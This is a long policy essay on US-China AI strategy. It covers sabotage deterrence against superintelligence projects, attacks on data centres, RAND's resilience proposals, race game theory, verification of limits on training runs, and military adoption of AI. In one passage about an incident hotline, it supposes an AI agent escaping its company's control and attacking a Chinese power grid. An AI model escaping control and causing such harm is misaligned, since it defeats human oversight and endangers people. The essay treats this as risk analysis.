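The faster AI research moves, the more disruption a saboteur must cause to hold it back. Suppose a project advances at *r* times today's pace while it is running, and sabotage shuts it down for part of each year. Its average pace is *r* multiplied by the share of the year in which it runs. To hold that average to today's pace, a saboteur must keep the project shut for half the year if *r* is 2, and for 90 percent of the year if *r* is 10. One successful attack won't do that unless the damage takes a very long time to repair. This is a reason to attack early, before research speeds up, but the evidence of a bid for superintelligence is weakest then.

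It leaves out sabotage that corrupts the model without stopping the work. If a company spent four months training on poisoned data before noticing, it would lose all four months. A physical attack could also do lasting harm by destroying chips that the owner couldn't replace. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also argue that the largest data centres produce too much heat to put underground easily, so a state that tried to protect them would fall behind in the race.

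Rehman and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could do enough damage. As Mazarr restates their objection, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker may need to hit fewer targets in the early stages of a project, if only a few sites can train the most advanced models. But a state that expected an attack would spread its chips across more sites, even if this made training less efficient.

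The RAND commentary makes a more basic objection. A state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rival sabotages it, so it might prefer to continue and risk sabotage. To use invented numbers, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage works with probability *p* and does nothing but end the programme, the attempt is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10. At *p* = 0.8, that comes to 10, so the state goes ahead. With these numbers, sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time to deter it.

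If a successful attack also does the state 50 units of harm, perhaps by destroying data centres the economy depends on, the attempt is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* − 10, which falls below zero once *p* exceeds 0.6. MAIM therefore deters better if it punishes the state as well as denying it superintelligence. But the more harm an attack does, the more likely the victim is to retaliate. The calculation also depends on the state losing nothing by giving up, which holds only if it trusts its own ability to stop the rival from carrying on alone.

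Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Threats aimed at recursion might push it towards safer methods. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a project and learning about it, which is less than the "assured" malfunction in the scheme's name. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't expect a state to press on at all costs against a robust response.

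### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026, the vulnerability of data centres to military attack was mostly inferred. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes fires, power cuts and further damage as firefighters put out the flames. A third site, in Bahrain, also suffered damage, possibly from a drone that struck nearby. According to Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before.

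The attacks support part of the case for MAIM. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out that operators protect data centers well against intruders but not against drones and missiles. A country with far fewer resources than China or the United States managed to hit them with fairly cheap weapons. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the physical damage as "moderate" but the disruption as extensive, affecting services from banking to consumer apps.

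That disruption is a poor measure of what would happen to an AI project. The Amazon sites provided cloud computing to customers across the Middle East, according to The Intercept (2026), and a bank that can't process payments suffers at once. A training run, however, can stop for a week and resume from its last saved copy, at another site if one has enough suitable chips. Such a site might be hard to find, because training a leading model can take more than 100,000 specialised chips packed closely together, according to West Point's Modern War Institute. A training centre could therefore be more fragile than an ordinary cloud site, or at least harder to replace.

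Iran's strikes also show little about escalation. Iran hit buildings a short flight away, in countries without nuclear weapons, during a war that had already begun. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas, or an American one on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, would have to reach much further and might start a war. Iran also wasn't trying to stop anyone from building advanced AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that its Revolutionary Guards threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid, a threat meant to protect power stations.

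### Keeping retaliation limited

MAIM is safest while covert sabotage works, because a victim may not know whom to blame or may prefer not to blame anyone publicly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Better AI could make projects this resistant by finding and fixing security flaws, as it has for Firefox, and the company closest to superintelligence would have the best AI for this work. The milder forms of sabotage might therefore stop working when rivals most wanted to use them.

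Hendrycks and Khoja thought in September 2025 that security at most AI companies was remarkably lax and would take a long time to fix. They also advise states against protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, wants states to hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it, and Frelinger and Mueller build a strategy on this kind of resilience. Rivals would find it hard to interpret such precautions correctly in any case, since companies also have to protect their models from ordinary criminals.

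In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether MAIM could match the reliability of nuclear retaliation and whether a victim could identify its attacker. They also suspect that governments might lack the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks. They add that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

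This reply explains why a state might expect an attack, but not why it would respond mildly to one. A government that lost a programme worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably retaliate against its main suspect, which might be the wrong country. The comparison with Iran has also become less reassuring since Hendrycks and Khoja made it. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which was striking targets in several neighbouring countries despite having no nuclear weapons. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and could retaliate with far more force.

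### Stokes's options against a Chinese AGI project

Jacob Stokes of CNAS brought the idea of attacking data centres to a wider public in September 2026. In his August report, he recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends diplomatic channels with allies and China to discuss AGI. At an online event a few days after publication, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

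The Chinese-language site 华侨网, in *“鲁莽至极”* (2026), summarises the South China Morning Post's account of the options, which range from diplomacy and espionage to cyber operations and "kinetic", or physical, attacks. These attacks include strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, which could be preventive, before China had an AGI. Stokes said that American intelligence agencies had for decades not been organised to steal technological secrets, so even espionage would need preparation.

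Some of the coverage confused asking whether a strike is feasible with recommending one. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is reasonably close to what Stokes said. But OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, presents the assessment as a proposal. The report's list of recommendations doesn't mention strikes, and Stokes concedes that they could draw the United States and China into a full-scale war, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). Agencies that took up his request might well conclude that no intelligence they could realistically collect would justify bombing China.

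William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future, and warned of a war between two nuclear-armed powers. This is a strong objection to carrying out a strike but a weaker one to studying the option, since officials who had never examined it might order a strike in a panic.

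Studying it in public also has drawbacks. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, noted that Stokes had worked on national security in the White House and argued that China should take the idea seriously. Hu wants Beijing to treat any such strike as a declaration of war and to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against the American mainland. He also wants a larger nuclear arsenal. Hu doesn't speak for the government, and he said that the aim was to deter an attack, but the response he describes goes far beyond the limited retaliation that MAIM depends on.

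Stokes's options also differ from MAIM in ways that would make them harder for Beijing to accept. They concern AGI, which Hendrycks and Khoja reject as too vague a threshold to shape a rival's expectations. They would also stop China from getting AGI first while American companies carried on. MAIM's threat applies to whoever gets close to superintelligence, and American companies are currently ahead, so if the United States adopted MAIM in earnest, the first data centres at risk would probably be its own.

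## The proposal to make the transition survivable through resilience and restraint

In April 2026, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND published a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". It is meant to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without a disastrous war, whoever builds it first and however long it takes. They would rather protect American data centres than threaten Chinese ones.

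The name recalls the phrase "ride out" from nuclear planning. A force with second-strike capability can ride out an attack, so its commanders needn't fire at the first warning. The American bomber force of the early 1950s could not, because it depended on a few crowded bases that a surprise attack might have destroyed. Another RAND team, led by Albert Wohlstetter, briefed the air force on the problem dozens of times. The United States later dispersed its bombers, put missiles in concrete silos and sent others to sea. The Soviet Union then had less to gain from striking first, and the United States had less reason to fear a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller draw on this history for AI.

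### What Rideout would protect, and against what

One half of the strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to cripple. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog review, lists measures such as hardened and duplicated infrastructure, dispersal, and protection for key staff. For example, a company that trains its best model at a single site could store spare electrical transformers and keep enough chips at a second site to resume training. A missile strike might then delay it by a few weeks instead of a year, and a rival would have less reason to launch one.

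The other half is to counter new enemy weapons that rely on AI, especially those that could tempt a rival into aggression. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller would set up a National Intelligence Center for AI to spot such weapons and a Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures. If Chinese drone swarms suddenly became much better at finding ships near Taiwan, for example, the centre should notice early. The agency would then pay for decoys and jammers before Beijing felt confident enough to invade.

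The review argues that new agencies probably wouldn't make anything faster, since they often add delays of their own. It also argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by relying on spies to detect dangerous uses of AI when they don't trust spies to tell when a rival is close to AGI. The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a new weapon usually has to appear in tests and exercises, whereas progress towards AGI can stay inside a company's computers. Mistakes would also do less harm under Rideout, where a false alarm wastes money on jammers, than under mutual assured AI malfunction, where it could start a war.

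Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not a strategy for winning the race to advanced AI or for slowing it. A sprint to AGI makes the United States safer only if several things go right, and the review lists five: America gets there first, the benefits come quickly, they last, rivals don't attack in the meantime, and society copes with the disruption. If each has an 80 percent chance and they are independent, all five happen only about a third of the time. They aren't really independent, since quick benefits would probably make a rival's attack more likely. Slowing down is also risky, because rivals might not slow down. Backup power and secure software would be useful in nearly every case, even if AGI were decades away.

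The cost is less clear. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap, but the measures include new agencies, duplicate facilities and engineers diverted from other work. Dispersing chips would also unintentionally slow American companies somewhat.

### Restraint and reassurance

Mueller had already compared ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A state can protect its project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or give its rival reasons to leave the project alone, such as openness about the work or a share in the technology. Rideout depends mostly on protection. Threats work poorly against hackers, saboteurs and assassins,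 who may stay anonymous.

Mazarr, also at RAND, puts more weight on reassurance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they want to subjugate anyone. His approach, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", also includes better intelligence on AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a broad programme to keep society running through cyberattacks and other disruptions. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would achieve little, given how little the two governments trust each other.

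Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that many of its discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, no single moment would let one country disarm the other. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is some evidence against gradual change, but a doubled rate is still far from a sudden leap. Faster progress in software also wouldn't undercut his point about manufacturing. He concedes that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden shift might still act on that belief.

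In other essays in the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether restraint should include slowing down. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks haste is the danger, because companies are already cutting corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competition gives the leader good reasons to keep secrets.

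### When racing is the best choice whatever the rival does

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when restraint is in a country's interest. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries choosing at the same time between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety.

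Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit *A*. The other can still adopt the technology later, for a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the careful country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Racing by either country also imposes a loss *c* on both, from accidents, misuse or war.

A country that races against a careful rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 20. The table gives the payoffs for a small and a large shared cost.

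| What the countries do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races, the other is careful | 70 for the racer, 30 for the other | 40 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 20 each |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side can put much trust in the other's promise to be careful, because each would gain by breaking its word.

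With a loss of 40, a country that races against a careful rival gets 40, but it would get 60 by being careful too, so neither country wants to break an agreement. If the rival races, however, a country gets 20 by racing and 0 by being careful, so it does better to race. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The shared danger makes cooperation stable once both countries expect it, but a country that loses confidence in the other will race.

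Resilience could help by narrowing the gap between *A*, the payoff for coming first, and *B*, the payoff for coming second. A country that can cope with coming second has a higher *B*, and its rival gains less by coming first. With a cost of only 10, raising *B* from 20 to anything above 60 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In this model, protecting a country against a rival's AGI also makes an agreement with that rival easier to keep.

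The results depend heavily on how Abraham and colleagues set up the game. They assume that both countries judge the dangers alike. If Washington thought the shared cost was 10 and Beijing thought it was 40, Washington would race and Beijing, expecting this, would race too. They also assume that a second racer adds no danger. If it raised the shared cost from 40 to 70, a country facing a racer would get 0 by being cautious and −10 by racing. Caution would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. They note that different assumptions about this cost, or an advantage to coming second, could change the outcome.

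Their report also considers countries that choose in each round whether to race or stay careful, until AGI arrives. Each might stay careful until it catches the other racing, and then race for good. If the shared cost is 10 and any profits earned before AGI are ignored, cooperation holds as long as AGI has less than an even chance of arriving in any one round, because a country gains from cheating only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. A round is in effect the time it takes to catch a cheat. Better inspections shorten rounds and so make cheating less attractive, while faster AI progress makes it more attractive.

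*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, is more pessimistic. It models a contest between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Repetition helps in Abraham and colleagues' model because the victim can punish a cheat later, but a country that expects a wonder weapon to disarm it may not expect to be able to retaliate. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Both papers therefore make cooperation depend on governments believing in those shared dangers, but neither can establish how large the dangers are.

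### What an agreement would have to verify

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a missile treaty. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, gave every long-range missile its own identifying number and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles are easier to count because they are large, have an obvious purpose and take a long time to build. An AI agreement might limit computing power, training runs or the use of finished models. Training runs are harder to check than computing power, and the use of finished models is harder still.

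Advanced chips are physical objects, and only a few factories make the best ones, so inspectors could count them as they left the factory and later check that they were where their owners said. Smuggling would weaken this system, and China would have to open its own factories to inspection. Even a perfect count wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the limit in 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days but be much easier to hide. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model in training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Both governments would have to trust the equipment that took the snapshots. The limit would also go out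 of date. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a permitted run could soon produce the kind of model negotiators had meant to prevent.

An agreement would also have to cover how companies use their models, because thousands of copies of a finished model could do AI research without a large training run. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for the collection, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed and often look identical. The same model could plan routes for an airline or raids for an air force. To tell the difference, inspectors might have to see what users asked the model to do, and would then learn the commercial and military secrets that governments most want to protect.

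Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of trying to control all AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to set military systems apart with watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government business and avoid losing access to rich markets. Separating military systems is more practical than inspecting every data centre, but current practice is moving towards shared systems. The Pentagon already gives staff access to the commercial models Gemini and Grok. Labelling military systems also wouldn't reveal a company's attempt to build superintelligence, since that work would look civilian until someone used the result in a war.

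Resilience and verification can conflict as well. Mazarr recommends both openness towards China and hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, but inspectors can't easily count chips that a government has hidden. Cold War negotiators faced a similar conflict and counted submarines' launch tubes, which left the submarines free to hide at sea. Counting chips at the factory rather than at the data centre might work similarly, although inspectors would then know how many chips a country had but not where it was using them.

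### What the US-China talks of autumn 2026 produced

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In the Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

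The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua referred only to artificial intelligence, which is what Washington means by "super intelligence".

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries were to use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. Two days before the summit, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

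In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance, a less established outlet, reported more progress. Its *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could cover a great deal or almost nothing. It also reports that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its controls on AI chip exports just before the meeting.

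The clearest military commitment comes from Bessent, who said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a narrower understanding about major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The difference matters because a rule for all military decisions would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while a rule for major decisions might only require what commanders already do.

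None of the reported commitments limits chips or training runs or provides for inspections. The warning line may still be useful because it works without inspections. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's control and attacked a Chinese power grid, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But Washington might hesitate to admit the escape, because doing so would reveal what the company's models could do.

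### Whether restraint rewards cheating and resilience comes too late

Critics who expect AGI to give a decisive advantage object that if the United States slows down and China secretly doesn't, China will get AGI first and the United States will lose. The payoff table supports this objection, since a country always does worst when it is careful and its rival races. Verification is also weakest where it would matter most, in research inside companies. An agreement to slow AI development is therefore hard to defend at present unless each side could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

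The complaint applies much less to Rideout, which asks nobody to slow down. It also mostly does not apply to Mazarr's pledge, which bans attacks on AI projects but allows research, and which he pairs with continued investment. A state that broke the pledge with missiles would be identified at once. Covert sabotage might go unnoticed, but it would do less harm to a well-protected project, and the United States has to expect sabotage even without a pledge.

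Timing is the more serious problem for resilience. The anonymous review objects that if AI rapidly improves itself, resilience may only postpone defeat. A country needs years to build substations and second data centres, and a rival with much faster research could move on to new weapons in the meantime.

Supporters of the proposal reply that a defender doesn't have to match every advance. It has to keep enough of its systems working that an attacker would expect serious losses and couldn't be sure of success, and the attacker would still need time to turn its research into weapons. RAND research on AI risk also treats resilience as a possible source of advantage, because damaging AI incidents may become more common and countries that handle them well could benefit more from AI. A country that fell behind at first might therefore do better later. This reply is persuasive if a rival's lead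 takes years to become usable force. If it takes months, only protection already in place would help. That is a reason to start early, but the protection might still not be enough.

Starting early depends on companies, since they own most of the data centres. A company racing to release its next model would rather use all its chips than keep some idle at a backup site in case of war. The US government would probably have to pay for the spare capacity or require it by law, and companies could reasonably object that their Chinese competitors did not have to do the same.

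## The view that adopting AI widely matters more than inventing AGI first

Some strategists doubt that the arrival of AGI would change much by itself. They think armed forces grow stronger by working a technology into their units, factories, training and doctrine (their agreed ways of fighting), and that this takes far longer than inventing or copying it. If they are right, a country that builds AGI first but uses it in only a few headquarters could lose to one that gets a slightly worse system a year later and uses it everywhere.

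### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks the rise of great powers depends more on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and machine tools, than on early control of a new industry, which many accounts credit. General-purpose technologies are useful in nearly every industry but take decades to spread, and the country that spreads them most widely pulls ahead even if others did more of the inventing.

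Before the First World War, for example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of chemistry, but American industry still pulled ahead. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the many ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt them to making sewing machines, bicycles and much else. Similarly, Japan took much of the world market for memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms used computers in more kinds of business, and Japan never overtook the United States.

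Ding's evidence concerns economic growth, which helps a country in a long war but doesn't decide battles. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, studied armed forces directly in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He asks how much an innovation costs and how far a force must reorganise to use it. A cheap innovation that requires little reorganisation spreads quickly, so its inventor's lead is short. One that requires a lot can give a long lead to whichever force reorganises first, even if another invented it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at carrier warfare. One reason is that the Royal Air Force had controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the interwar years and gave priority to bombers.

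Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies this reasoning to AI, which he compares to the combustion engine rather than to any particular weapon. If military AI comes mainly from commercial products, rivals can buy much the same tools and the first mover gains little. If military uses prove hard to build from commercial products, however, Horowitz expects early movers such as the United States and China to keep their advantage for longer.

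CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides a revolution in military affairs into technological change, new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation. Tanks show why technology alone isn't enough. In May 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some had thicker armour and better guns. But many French tanks had no radio, and the army had spread much of the fleet among infantry units, while Germany had grouped its tanks into divisions that could move fast and fight together.

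A slow adopter can waste even a clear technical lead. Suppose one country gets a better model in January and takes three years to put it into service, while a rival gets an equivalent model six months later and takes two years. The rival's troops will have it six months earlier. If this pattern continues, the technical leader's forces will always be using older models than the rival's, and faster research will widen the gap in capability. People who expect AI to improve very quickly therefore have at least as much reason to care about adoption as people who don't.

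### What slows adoption, and whether AGI would help

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can change. Their comparisons include electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around small motors, one at each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays for AI as well, especially where mistakes could kill people.

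That description seems to fit an army well. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret, so planners who cite the essay are applying its reasoning to a field its evidence doesn't cover. Armed forces could adopt AI faster or slower than businesses do. Ukrainian drone makers have changed their designs within weeks, because units that fall behind get killed. An army at peace gets much weaker feedback and may not discover that it is using new technology badly until it has to fight, whereas a shop that makes the same mistake loses customers within a year or so.

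AGI might also break the historical pattern. In Ding's account, the bottleneck is people with the right skills, and no machine tool could train the mechanics who used it. An AGI could write the software that connects a forty-year-old radar to a new drone, draft the manuals and coach every sergeant individually. Adoption would still have to wait for the government to decide who may authorise a strike, for builders to finish the ammunition plant, and for a brigade commander to learn to trust a system that had failed in last month's exercise. Probably the most important unknown in the argument is how much of today's delay comes from a shortage of skill and how much from these other causes. Historical cases can't resolve this, because no earlier technology could do the work of the engineers who installed it.

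### Genius and speed against a competent enemy

In an essay for Perry World House, Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks what AGI could do against an enemy who fights well. He takes no view on how soon AGI might arrive.

Such an enemy can act unpredictably. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and chooses by tossing a coin. An attacker who has to choose at the same moment will run into the defence half the time, however clever the attacker is. In practice, the defender has to move troops to the chosen pass, so an attacker who could watch the roads would do better, but that advantage would come more from sensors than from cleverness.

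Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the most famous modern case of one side outwitting the other, and Weisiger points out how risky it was. If French and British commanders had worked out the German plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky. Weisiger also expects a newly fielded AGI to have weaknesses that an enemy would try to find, since current models solve problems impressively but still make basic errors.

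He is similarly sceptical about the battlefield. Forces that spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time are very hard to break through. An AGI could perhaps find the route through them with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Well-supplied defenders who used advanced AI themselves would be even harder to attack.

Weisiger argues that even if speed matters more than cleverness, as it might when a swarm of drones overwhelms a position before anyone there can react, forces can get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI. Weisiger adds that every success attracts countermeasures. Most drones in Ukraine in 2024 depended on a radio link to a human pilot, as Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so both sides jammed the links, and soldiers also put up nets. Firepower between strong armies is so heavy that no system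 survives for long, so a force with AGI could fight only as fast as its suppliers replaced its equipment.

AGI could weaken this argument about resupply if robots eventually ran the factories. Until then, heavy losses favour the side that can manufacture more. Weisiger's last objection would apply even with robotic factories, since the United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. Militaries still have reason to adopt AI, because he also expects the gap to widen between forces that have absorbed it and those that haven't.

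### Drones, data, munitions and staff tools first

Planners who accept this reasoning buy drones and munitions first because a war between strong powers uses up both very quickly. A state that can make 100,000 drones a month can replace its losses and change the design as the enemy adapts, while a state with a better design but a small factory can do neither.

Adoption also depends on data, because a targeting system is useless if it can't read the army's own sensors. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told the national security outlet The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is getting from a prototype to trusted operational use. Programmes get stuck for lack of clean data, secure places to run the software and clear rules about who may use it. He thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts from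 their quality to how quickly a force deploys them and how willing it is to rely on them. Connections are also a problem, because an enemy would try to cut the link to any model that runs in the cloud. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons.

AI tools for staff work are cheap, and officers can catch many of their errors before anyone gets hurt. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the American staff system as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that is too slow for modern war. It recommends smaller staffs that use AI to combine intelligence and suggest actions, cutting some decisions from days to minutes. That would change people's jobs as well as their software. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI-enabled command redistributes thinking between people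 and machines, whereas older systems relied on officers to collect and compare information by hand, step by step. Officers then need training in when to doubt the machine, and this takes longer than buying the software.

People who hold this view argue that a focus on AGI has several drawbacks. The expense is the least convincing, because private companies pay for most of the research. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the easiest way to keep the best models from rivals is to let very few people use them. Ministers may also put off buying good systems while they wait for extraordinary ones. Weisiger, like Mitre and Mazarr, also worries about leaders who act on exaggerated beliefs about AI.

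Wide adoption can be dangerous too. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, agrees that organisation, culture and doctrine will shape how AI affects the military balance, but warns that military AI could make forces deadlier, spread dangerous capabilities and strengthen non-state armed groups. A race to adopt AI, like a race to invent AGI, can also frighten neighbouring states.

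### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. In an assessment they call preliminary, Burdette and colleagues conclude that American forces should look for ways to use AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", which would mean changing how those forces have traditionally operated.

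### Quantity or quality

Burdette and colleagues expect AI to favour quantity. A robotic aircraft needs no pilot, ejection seat or years of flying practice, so a force can store it like a missile and accept losing it. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example, in which 300 excellent autonomous jets face 950 cheaper drones. In an even fight, the jets would shoot down nine drones for every jet lost.

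The calculation uses the Lanchester square law, a model from the First World War. If every aircraft can shoot at every enemy, a larger force inflicts more losses and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

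That result requires the drones to fight all at once. If they arrive a few at a time, perhaps because they have too few runways or must cross a wide sea, numbers count only once instead of being squared. The jets' strength is then 9 × 300, or 2,700, against the drones' 950, and the jets win with about 194 left. Whether mass prevails therefore depends partly on logistics, and a country that bought drones without bases to launch them from would waste its money.

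Cost strengthens the case for quantity. ScienceBlog reports that, by one estimate in the RAND study, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A state could therefore field 4.7 times as many robotic fighters for the same money, which under the square law makes up for a quality advantage of about 22 to 1. Burdette and colleagues suspect that the largest quality advantage a side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent is about nine to one, roughly the edge Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51 in 1945.

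An AGI might exceed that historical ceiling, since nobody in 1945 had machines that could design aircraft. But it would have to exceed it by a lot, and the obvious use of an AGI that designs weapons would be to improve the cheap drones. The contest would then depend again on who could build more of them.

### Hiding or finding

Burdette and colleagues think AI could help forces hide at least as much as it helps an enemy find them. Many people expect it to make the battlefield transparent by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any analyst could. But the "fog of war machines" that Burdette and colleagues describe would coordinate swarms of decoys, time troop movements for when no satellite was overhead, fake radio traffic and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Software could run these deceptions continuously, without the talented amateurs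 that past ones often relied on.

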